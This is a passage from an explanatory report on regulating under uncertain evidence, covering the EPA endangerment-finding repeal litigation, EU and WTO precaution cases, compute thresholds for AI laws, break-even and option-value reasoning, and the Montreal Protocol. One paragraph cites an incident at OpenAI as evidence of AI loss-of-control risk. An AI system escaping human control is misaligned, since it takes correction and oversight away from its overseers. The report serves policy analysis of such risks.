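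The switch helps the agency because the science doesn't matter if the agency never had the power to regulate. If it had instead claimed that the science no longer supported the finding, it would have had to explain under *FCC v. Fox* why it was contradicting its own earlier findings of fact, despite the National Academies' disagreement.

Kranz and colleagues doubt that the EPA has avoided the scientific questions. Its claim that regulation would be futile depends on its own modelling, which attributed to US vehicles 7% of the projected global increase in emissions by 2100 but only 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimetres of sea-level rise. Calling these effects too small to matter is partly a scientific conclusion. The Supreme Court also rejected the idea in 2007 that a small step against a large problem is worthless. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding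 Repeal* goes further and accuses the agency of disguising scientific claims as statutory ones to avoid the need for evidence. The organisation is suing the EPA over the repeal, but the modelling gives its accusation some support.

Two groups of opponents, one of them 24 state attorneys general, also petitioned the EPA in April to reconsider the final rule on procedural grounds, arguing that it relied on technical analysis done after public comment had closed. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that many of them gave notice in June that they would sue because the agency had ignored the petitions. The notice started a 180-day period that ends around 9 December. If the judges accept the procedural complaint, they could send the rule back without deciding anything about climate change or the agency's powers.

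The EPA's best argument is that the law has changed since 2007. It points out that the Supreme Court never reviewed the 2009 finding itself and has since adopted the major questions doctrine and abandoned *Chevron*. Kranz and colleagues reply that the *Massachusetts* decision didn't rely on *Chevron*, because the Court thought the statute was unambiguous. The text of that decision better supports their position. But none of the five justices in the majority is still on the Court. In a solo 2026 concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had already ruled in 2014 that "air pollutant" does not include greenhouse gases. The Harvard lawyers think he misread the 2014 case, which concerned a different part of the Act.

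The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. The D.C. Circuit has combined the challenges into one case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (Martire, 2026). The American Petroleum Institute, which commissioned the 1968 report on carbon dioxide, is among those that asked to intervene. In May a group of young challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal while it considers the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database. By mid-August the judges had still not set a timetable for written arguments on the main questions, a delay criticised in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. The case was still pending on 19 November, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026). The law firm Jenner & Block, in *EPA Endangerment Finding Repeal Upends Federal Climate Regulation*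 (2026), thought a resolution could take two years or more.

For now, an agency has undone a major rule even as the scientific consensus behind it grew stronger, and carmakers have no federal duty to limit greenhouse gases while the courts decide. If the courts accept the agency's reading of the Act as the statute's single best meaning under *Loper Bright*, a later administration could not return to the old reading unless Congress changed the law. If they reject both the reading and the claim of futility, an agency that still wanted to withdraw the finding would have to argue about the science.

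### The European test

European judges have stated more directly how much evidence a protective rule needs. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and spread to people, leaving doctors unable to treat serious infections with a related group of drugs. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country whose evidence had prompted the ban.

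Pfizer lost its case against the Council in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), where the Court of First Instance applied the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection. The Council could act before the risk was fully proved, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific evidence. The data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk, and the institutions needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. They could not require the company to prove zero risk, because nobody can.

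The court also explained that a scientific advisory committee's opinion does not bind the institutions, because its members have expertise but no democratic responsibility. But an institution that rejects the opinion must give reasons and support them with evidence of at least comparable scientific weight. The Council met this standard by using parts of the committee's own analysis, along with Danish research and reports from other expert bodies.

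Most disputed claims about AI fall in the wide gap the test leaves between conjecture and established risk. Documented misuse of AI in cyberattacks is clearly more than hypothetical. Loss of control would be harder to classify. Before 2026 a company could have called it speculation, but regulators can now cite the incident at OpenAI, although it does not show how likely a severe case is. Even a risk that passes the test would justify only proportionate measures, so the same evidence could satisfy *Pfizer* for a reporting duty but not for a ban.

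### What trade law adds

A rule that is valid under a country's own law can still breach its trade commitments. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, in effect since 1995, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as pests and contaminated food. Governments may choose their level of protection, but they must base their measures on a risk assessment and may not maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence".

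As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient, if it bases the measure on the pertinent information it has. It must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. WTO judges have held that a government must meet all four conditions. Evidence is insufficient when it doesn't permit an adequate risk assessment, and the judges have distinguished this from uncertainty. A government cannot use the exception just because researchers who have studied a subject thoroughly still disagree.

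The leading dispute concerned the European Community's ban, from 1989, on imports of meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the Europeans. Their studies showed that hormones could in general cause cancer, but did not examine the residues left in meat when farmers used them to promote growth. One expert had estimated that about one in a million women would get breast cancer from eating such meat. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not based it on studies of those residues.

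The ruling did not require scientific consensus. The Appellate Body said that a responsible government may act in good faith on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected sources", particularly when the risk is to life and seems imminent. A government could also consider real-world risks, including farmers' misuse of the hormones. The Europeans lost because their evidence, whether from a majority or a minority of scientists, did not address the specific risk they were regulating, which was much the same mistake OSHA had made with benzene.

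The Europeans kept the ban. In 1999 the United States imposed 100% duties on $116.8 million a year of European goods, and Canada retaliated on a smaller scale. The Europeans had not invoked Article 5.7 in the original case, but in 2003 they reissued the ban in a new form, permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. A second round of litigation ended in 2008 without a decision on whether the new bans were lawful. The parties settled the following year, when the Europeans offered a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle. Trade law had put a price on keeping a poorly supported rule, but it could not force anyone to repeal it. (The WTO heard a related dispute over modified crops.)

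The agreement on health measures does not cover AI models. A government that thought a foreign compute rule discriminated against its companies would more likely challenge it under the WTO's agreements on technical barriers to trade or on services. These forbid some unnecessary restrictions but impose no general duty to base a rule on a risk assessment, and they contain exceptions for national security. The WTO's enforcement is weak because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019. Article 5.7 of the health agreement is still a useful template for AI legislation, since it lets a government act early but requires it to look for better evidence and reconsider.

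### Legislatures can choose a number, agencies have to explain it

All the American cases above concern agencies. When Congress or a state legislature writes a number into a law, judges normally ask only whether the choice could have had a rational purpose. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." It added that drawing any line will leave similar cases on opposite sides. A legislature could therefore set a compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP without a study showing that 10²⁵ would be worse.

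The most relevant exception is freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech and extremism. A duty to publish opinions about a model's dangers could face a similar challenge, but a challenge to a duty to tell a regulator how many FLOP a training run used would be much less likely to succeed. EU courts also examine legislation somewhat more closely than American courts do. They allow legislators wide discretion on technical questions, but expect them to be able to produce the basic facts they relied on and to choose proportionate means.

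An agency that later changes the number must usually publish its proposal, answer significant comments and connect the new figure to the purpose of the law. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), a case about the thresholds for relaxing price controls on telephone companies, the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency need not identify the best threshold "with pinpoint precision" if it explains how the one it chose relates to the problem. An agency that raised an AI threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to explain why it no longer needed to cover the models in between. It could point to tests of those models, or to better safeguards. If it said only that larger models now existed, a court might well ask why that made the smaller ones less dangerous.

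An outdated threshold is easy to keep. The legislature needed little evidence to choose it, but the agency needs a good deal to change it and risks a lawsuit when it does. Doing nothing is safer, because courts give an agency even more latitude when it refuses a request to make a new rule. Some AI laws let officials amend the threshold, but those officials still need evidence to justify the change. A legislature can reduce the problem by requiring a review on a fixed date and listing the evidence that officials should consider.

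As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI compute threshold is valid. The laws are recent, and some early American thresholds were withdrawn before anyone could test them in court. President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A direct challenge to Biden's threshold would have been difficult because the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In Europe, the period for asking the courts to annul the AI Act ended in 2024, but a company fined by the European Commission could still argue that the Act's threshold is unlawful.

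An American administration could also impose a compute threshold through export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Congress has exempted these controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its requirement to invite public comments and its test for arbitrary decisions. An agency could therefore set or change the threshold with almost as much freedom as a legislature, and an AI developer would have few ways to make the agency show its evidence.

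## How to decide while the evidence is incomplete

Courts and trade tribunals mostly decide whether a government may act on incomplete evidence, and leave open whether it should. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to make that choice.

### The break-even probability

The simplest method compares expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that a technology causes a particular disaster in a given year, *L* the loss if it does, *e* the share of that loss a rule would prevent, and *C* the yearly cost of the rule, including any benefits people forgo because of it. The rule is worth having when

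*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* × *e*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Unlike a simple weighing of false positives against false negatives, this version allows for a rule that prevents only some of the harm and has costs even when the danger is real.

A hypothetical rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent 20% of a $500 billion loss. It breaks even if the annual probability of that loss, *p*, is 1 / (500 × 0.2), or 1%. The regulator only needs to know whether *p* is above 1%, so an official who estimates it at 2% and one who estimates it at 15% should both support the rule. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

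| Change to the example | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The rule costs $100 million | 0.1% |
| The rule costs $10 billion | 10% |
| The rule prevents 2% of the loss | 10% |
| The rule prevents 80% of the loss | 0.25% |
| The loss is $50 billion | 10% |
| The loss is $5 trillion | 0.1% |

A tenfold error about how well the rule works matters as much as a tenfold error about the danger, though people argue far more about the danger. The value of *e* is negative if a rule makes the disaster more likely, for example by driving developers to a country with weaker safeguards. Such a rule is unjustified at any value of *p*, and it does more harm when *p* is higher.

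It is easy to compare probabilities that cover different time periods by mistake. A 5% chance over ten years is about 0.5% a year, which is below this rule's break-even point of 1% a year.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $500 billion as equal to a certain loss of $5 billion, and most people don't. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of choosing between a sure loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, but most people would rather lose the $20, for the same reason they buy insurance. A government that shares this attitude might reasonably adopt a rule somewhat below its break-even point.

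### When waiting is worth something

The break-even test compares adopting a rule now with never adopting it, but a regulator can often wait, learn more and then decide. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry showed why the option to wait matters when a decision is hard to undo. In the standard example, a landowner can clear a forest for farming. If she keeps the forest, she can still clear it next year, but if she clears it now and later learns that it held something valuable, she can't get it back. Clearing it now therefore has to meet a stricter test than a comparison of average benefits.

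A regulator can be in a similar position. Suppose the disaster in the earlier example is equally likely to have a 3% yearly probability or to be impossible, and a one-year study will show which is true. If the danger is real, the rule prevents an expected $3 billion of losses a year at a cost of $1 billion, a net gain of $2 billion. If it isn't, the rule wastes $1 billion a year. The average probability is 1.5%, so adopting the rule at once passes the break-even test. The table shows four cases over ten years, ignoring interest.

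| Choice | Net benefit if the danger is real | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no chance of repeal | $20 billion | −$10 billion | $5 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if the danger is real | $18 billion | 0 | $9 billion |
| Adopt now, and repeal after a year if the danger is not real | $20 billion | −$1 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Wait a year, when the delay halves the rule's later effect | $4.5 billion | 0 | $2.25 billion |

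If the government could never repeal the rule, it would do better to wait. Waiting is worth $4 billion more than the best immediate commitment. This difference is the option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the increase in expected benefits from waiting. If the government could easily repeal the rule, it should adopt it now and use the study to decide whether to keep it. A sunset clause makes this easier by ending the rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.

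The last row adds irreversible harm. For example, a developer might publish a model's parameters during the year of delay, and nobody could recall the copies. Early action then has an option value of its own, and even a rule the government could never repeal would be better than waiting.

The example also gives the value of information, which is the most that the regulator should pay for the study. Without the study, the best choice is to adopt the rule for all ten years, with an average benefit of $5 billion. With the study and a rule that the government can repeal, the average is $9.5 billion, so the study is worth up to $4.5 billion. The study would be worth nothing if the two possible probabilities were 2% and 4%, because the regulator would keep the rule either way. A modest finding about a probability near the break-even point can therefore be worth much more to a regulator than research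 that settles a scientific dispute but wouldn't change the decision.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why this kind of option value is never negative. Someone who will learn the truth before choosing can pick the better action in each case, so her expected result is E[max(*A*, *B*)], where *A* and *B* are the uncertain benefits of the two actions. Someone who must choose beforehand can expect only max(E[*A*], E[*B*]), which can't be larger, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. The argument holds even without a dislike of risk, but only if the evidence arrives. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

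With AI, some evidence may become available only if a rule requires it. If the study in the example needed test results that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, a regulator who waited a year would know no more than before. This strengthens Casper and colleagues' argument for adopting reporting duties early. It gives much less support to a ban, because a ban is more burdensome and can stop the activity researchers need to study.

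*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a pollution example in which irreversible policy costs favor waiting and irreversible damage favors acting early. A policy with a one-off cost of $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but after ten years this will become either $10 or $30, with equal odds. About 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. The policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its benefit is $2.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and adopting the policy only if the damage turns out to be high, is worth $87 million more than adopting it now.

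If the pollution disappears at only 1% a year, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million. If the rate stays at 2% but the possible damage widens to $0 or $40 a ton, waiting is better by $506 million, although the average damage is the same.

That last result holds even though the worst case has become worse, because a regulator who waited still adopts the policy in that case, ten years late. The difference comes from the good outcome, in which she now avoids spending $2 billion on something completely harmless. Under this "good news principle", as Pindyck calls it, greater uncertainty is not in itself a reason to act early. The result depends on a late policy still being able to prevent most of the future damage. A disaster that could happen during the wait, and that no later policy could repair, would need a different model.

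Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that, in work of this kind, sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. Regulators who want to act early on AI can therefore strengthen their case by making a rule cheap to comply with and easy to remove. Economists have rarely measured option value, so its practical importance is less clear. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions about the forests' value mattered considerably more.

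### Weak and strong precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle often do without this arithmetic. In its weak form, the principle only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delaying protective measures. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, applies this rule only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to "cost-effective measures". The stronger Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and does not require the threatened harm to be serious or irreversible.

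Sunstein sets out four versions that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. The right-hand column shows what each might mean for AI.

| Version | What it requires | A possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Allow a reporting duty before anyone has proved the danger |
| Margin of safety | Set limits below the level at which harm appears | Start duties well below the smallest model that tests have found dangerous |
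| Best available technology | Use the best protection unless the risk is shown to be negligible | Require the strongest known safeguards on every large model |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the risk is shown to be negligible | Ban large training runs until developers prove them safe |

Sunstein accepts the weak form, which he considers a truism but a useful one, because some people demand certainty before spending anything. But it doesn't specify how much to do. He suggests matching the response to the evidence: weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and even stronger evidence a duty to control it. The break-even formula supports this ordering as long as the lighter measures are much cheaper and still do some good.

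He objects to the strong form because it rules out every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident, but it may lead to more burning of coal, which adds to air pollution and global warming. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from patients who need them. When the US government considered cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close small water systems and leave people drinking from private wells with even more arsenic.

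A pause in AI training would face the same difficulty. It might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay medical discoveries or give less careful developers time to catch up. Neither the advocates of a pause nor the developers who oppose it could meet a requirement to prove that their preferred course carries no appreciable risk.

Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and notice dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to neglect how probable a harm is and what else a regulation will change. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he recommends balancing costs against benefits. This is reasonable advice, but it can settle little when the science is poor, as the arsenic rule shows. Sunstein puts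 the rule's cost at more than $200 million a year and the lives saved at anywhere from 5 to 112 a year, so each life saved would cost between about $1.8 million and $40 million. US agencies value a life at more than $10 million, so the rule's benefits could be worth much more or much less than its cost.

Defenders of the strong principle deny that it has to be applied so literally. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, treats it as a rule that puts the burden of proof on firms, which must research the risks of their products. Drug approval works like this in most countries. The company pays for the trials, and regulators approve drugs with known side effects if the benefits are large enough. This answers the charge of paralysis, because the regulator can accept reasonable evidence of safety. But drug companies have an established method of proof,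 the clinical trial. AI developers don't yet have an equivalent, so a duty to prove safety could amount to a ban until they do.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that the risks of different options are not always equally well understood. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes their 2013 case for precaution, in which a regulator chooses between a familiar option and one whose results depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is. The argument depends on that assumption, and experience with industrial chemicals gives it some support, but AI could also bring benefits that nobody had expected.

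Another defence restricts the principle to special cases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Loss of control over AI might meet the first two conditions. Many people would say it fails the third, since they hope AI will bring cures and much greater wealth. The case for applying Gardiner's rule is stronger if society could get most of those benefits from less capable or more slowly developed systems.

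Economists have also found some support for precaution within ordinary decision theory. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich identify three effects that may be consistent with it: irreversibility, a precautionary effect like the one that makes people save more when their future income is uncertain, and ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown odds). None of these effects would justify banning an activity just because its safety is unproven. Gollier and Treich also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to keep out foreign competitors.

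### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid these trade-offs by leaving policy to officials. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone testing whether a batch of belt buckles is defective.

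The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". If Rudner is right, deciding that the science is sufficient is partly a value judgement.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists make such judgements long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Other pathologists re-examined the same slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and each reading gave different counts. The seven experts in 1990 disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Their results led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

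Dioxin will look safer if a pathologist classes every borderline slide as healthy, and more dangerous if they class every one as cancerous. Hiding which animals received the chemical would usually spread such errors evenly, but here the pathologists could tell because high doses had visibly damaged the liver in other ways. Most of the borderline cases were also in the high-dose groups. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider whether a mistake that imposed excessive costs on industry would be worse than one that harmed public health.

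The size of an experiment raises a similar problem. Dow used about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million. AI evaluators also have to decide how many tests to run. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing 50 attempts in a row. Whether 50 is enough depends on what would happen if someone used the model for that task.

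Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. A scientist who tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus may not know whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to animals. The two uses require different levels of certainty, so no single decision to accept the batch would suit both, but doctors and vets could each use the probability that it is safe to make their own decision.

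Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a hypothesis about it, which seems right. A forecaster can say there is a 70% chance of rain without first deciding how bad it would be if that figure were wrong.

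Douglas raises a harder problem for Jeffrey's view, which is that officials who receive a single probability can't tell how the pathologists treated the borderline slides. Scientists can reduce this problem by reporting the result twice, once with every borderline case counted as cancer and once with none. The philosopher Gregor Betz goes further and argues that scientists can give useful advice without making value judgements if they report enough ranges and state enough of their assumptions. He cites the IPCC's work in support, but *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes this. Ward and Creel, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, also doubt that hedging can keep values out of science, though they think there are political reasons for scientists to hedge what they tell the public.

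Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim, even if scientists can't achieve it fully. An assessment of an AI model could report how the result changes if evaluators count partial help with a weapon as success or allow twice as many attempts. Officials could then apply their own view of the stakes. But an assessment can't report every choice and stay readable, so its writers have to judge which ones matter most.

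### When experts' probabilities are far apart

All these methods work better when experts' probabilities are reasonably close. Their estimates for AI catastrophes can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and some researchers reject such estimates altogether. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it.

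*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), a post by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, replies that people can sometimes foresee a disaster without statistics. Its example is Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt before it did in 1980. The example is weaker than it looks, because the geologists based their warning on the dates of earlier eruptions. A better reply is that refusing to estimate *p* doesn't remove it from the decision. If a government accepts the figures for the $1 billion rule's cost, its effect and the size of the loss, but still rejects the rule, it is acting as if *p* were below 1%.

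Combining the estimates is also difficult. Suppose three equally respected experts put the yearly probability at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. Their average is about 3.4%, well above the 1% break-even point, but almost all of it comes from one expert. The median is 0.1%, well below the break-even point, so the regulator's decision depends on which of the two she uses. The average is the correct input for an expected-loss calculation if she believes each expert is equally likely to be right. But that belief is hard to defend when nobody can check the experts' records on similar questions, and it lets one extreme estimate decide the policy.

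A regulator could instead look for a rule that she would not regret much whichever estimate proved correct. Regret here means the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available to someone who knew the true probability. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the "minimax regret" method, which chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies this method to a $500 billion loss and three invented rules, with net benefits in billions of dollars a year.

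| Option | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | If *p* is 0.01% | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Light rule | 0.02 | 1% | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.48 | 9.5 |
| Medium rule | 1 | 20% | −0.99 | 0 | +9 | 1 |
| Strict rule | 20 | 60% | −20 | −17 | +10 | 20 |

The medium rule comes out best by this method, although it is not the best choice at any of the three probabilities. If the regulator dismisses the 10% estimate as not credible, the light rule comes out best, with a largest regret of only $20 million. She therefore doesn't have to assign weights to the experts, but she still has to decide whose estimates to take seriously. The table also omits any evidence that a light rule would produce, which could be worth more than the harm the rule prevents directly.

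At $10 million a life, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, counting only the eight billion people alive now. A rule that costs $1 billion a year and prevents 1% of that loss breaks even if the yearly probability of extinction is about 1 in 800,000. The median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament were 3% for AI experts and about 0.4% for superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these come to about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 20,000 a year, so both groups should support the rule. If it cost $100 billion a year, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 8,000, and the two groups would disagree again.

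With a loss that large, the result depends almost entirely on whether the rule prevents 1% of it, and nobody has evidence for that figure. If the rule prevented a thousandth of 1%, it would break even at about 1 in 800, and neither group's estimate would justify spending $1 billion on it. If the rule made extinction even slightly more likely, for example by moving development to less careful laboratories, the same loss would count against it.

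## Rules made before and after consensus: ozone, gene splicing and modified crops

Officials have regulated other technologies without agreed probabilities of harm, sometimes before scientists reached a consensus. Governments agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals while scientists were still arguing about the hole over Antarctica. Biologists restricted gene splicing before anyone had found a danger in it, and relaxed the restrictions as the evidence came in. The United States and Europe adopted opposite rules for modified crops, and kept them after scientists largely agreed that the approved products were safe to eat.

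### Ozone: a treaty before the explanation

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine atom can then react again, so a single one can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer.

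The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss from them. Its National Academy of Sciences had by then broadly supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Pumps and other gases did the same job cheaply, and many shoppers had already switched. Progress then stalled. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 2–4% in 1984, so anyone who disliked the latest figure had reason to wait for the next one. Meanwhile, the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to make specific cuts.

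Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than 30% since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. The reactions that Molina and Rowland described should have done most of their damage about 40 kilometres up, but the Antarctic loss was much lower. Some researchers blamed chlorine, and others blamed solar activity or changes in air circulation. In 1986 Susan Solomon and several colleagues proposed that reactions on the surface of polar stratospheric clouds convert harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. Scientists sent research aircraft into the hole in August and September 1987 to test the explanations. On 30 September, two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, they announced their first results, which pointed to chlorine.

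The negotiators had left the ozone hole out of their case because nobody could explain it, but they did have some scientific consensus behind them. An international assessment published in 1986, with contributions from about 150 scientists, found that CFCs were building up in the atmosphere and that continued growth in emissions would eventually deplete the ozone layer. Experts disagreed about how large the loss would be, how soon it would come and whether the hole was part of it.

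Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. It required them to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of these CFCs had ten more years to comply. The negotiators knew less about halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. One option in a draft from the talks, organised by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), would have frozen halons only after the first scientific review in 1990. The final treaty set a freeze from 1992 without waiting for the review.

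### How governments tightened the treaty

The first cuts were so small that the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising even if every country had complied. In March 1988 an international panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that chlorine from human activity was the main cause of the ozone hole, and found that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere. Within days DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would stop producing them.

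In London in 1990, governments agreed to end the production of CFCs and halons by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries switch. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the CFC deadline for developed countries forward to the end of 1995 and added controls on HCFCs, which companies were using as less harmful replacements. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists further changes in 1995, 1997 and 1999.

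A start-and-strengthen rule begins with modest limits and includes a way to tighten them. At Montreal, governments tied that process to scientific assessment. Under Article 6, they must review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each review, they must convene expert panels on technology and economics as well as atmospheric science.

Article 2 lets governments act on the answers quickly. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that meets certain other conditions can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered by the treaty. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months later. Adding a new chemical takes longer because the change binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1987 text also made the 50% cut automatic unless a large majority voted to stop it.

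Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Monitoring has also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

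### Why Montreal worked

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, presented the treaty in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) as a case of governments acting on a serious risk before anyone had proved it. The dates support him, but uncertainty was just as great in early 1985, when the same governments refused to promise any cuts. A willingness to act without proof therefore can't be the whole explanation.

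Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives most of the credit to expert assessment in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). For ten years, individual studies had settled little because each side could cite the ones it preferred. The 1986 assessment combined the evidence and was authoritative enough to narrow what negotiators could credibly dispute. After 1987 the technology panels mattered even more. Many of their members were engineers from companies that used CFCs, and they kept finding that industries could give them up faster and more cheaply than expected. Some electronics makers found they could skip the step of cleaning circuit boards with CFCs.

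Sunstein puts more weight on national self-interest. In a 2007 article comparing the Montreal and Kyoto treaties, he cites an Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the original Montreal cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Such long forecasts are rough, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if they were a fiftieth of the estimate. The Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad bargain for the United States by the same kind of calculation. The argument from self-interest is weaker for the European Community, which had large CFC exports and held out for smaller cuts during much of the Montreal negotiation.

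These explanations are compatible. The American government could not estimate how many cancers a treaty would prevent until scientists had estimated how much ozone would be lost without one. Sunstein's figures help to explain why the United States wanted a treaty, while Parson's account better explains how governments moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out in three years.

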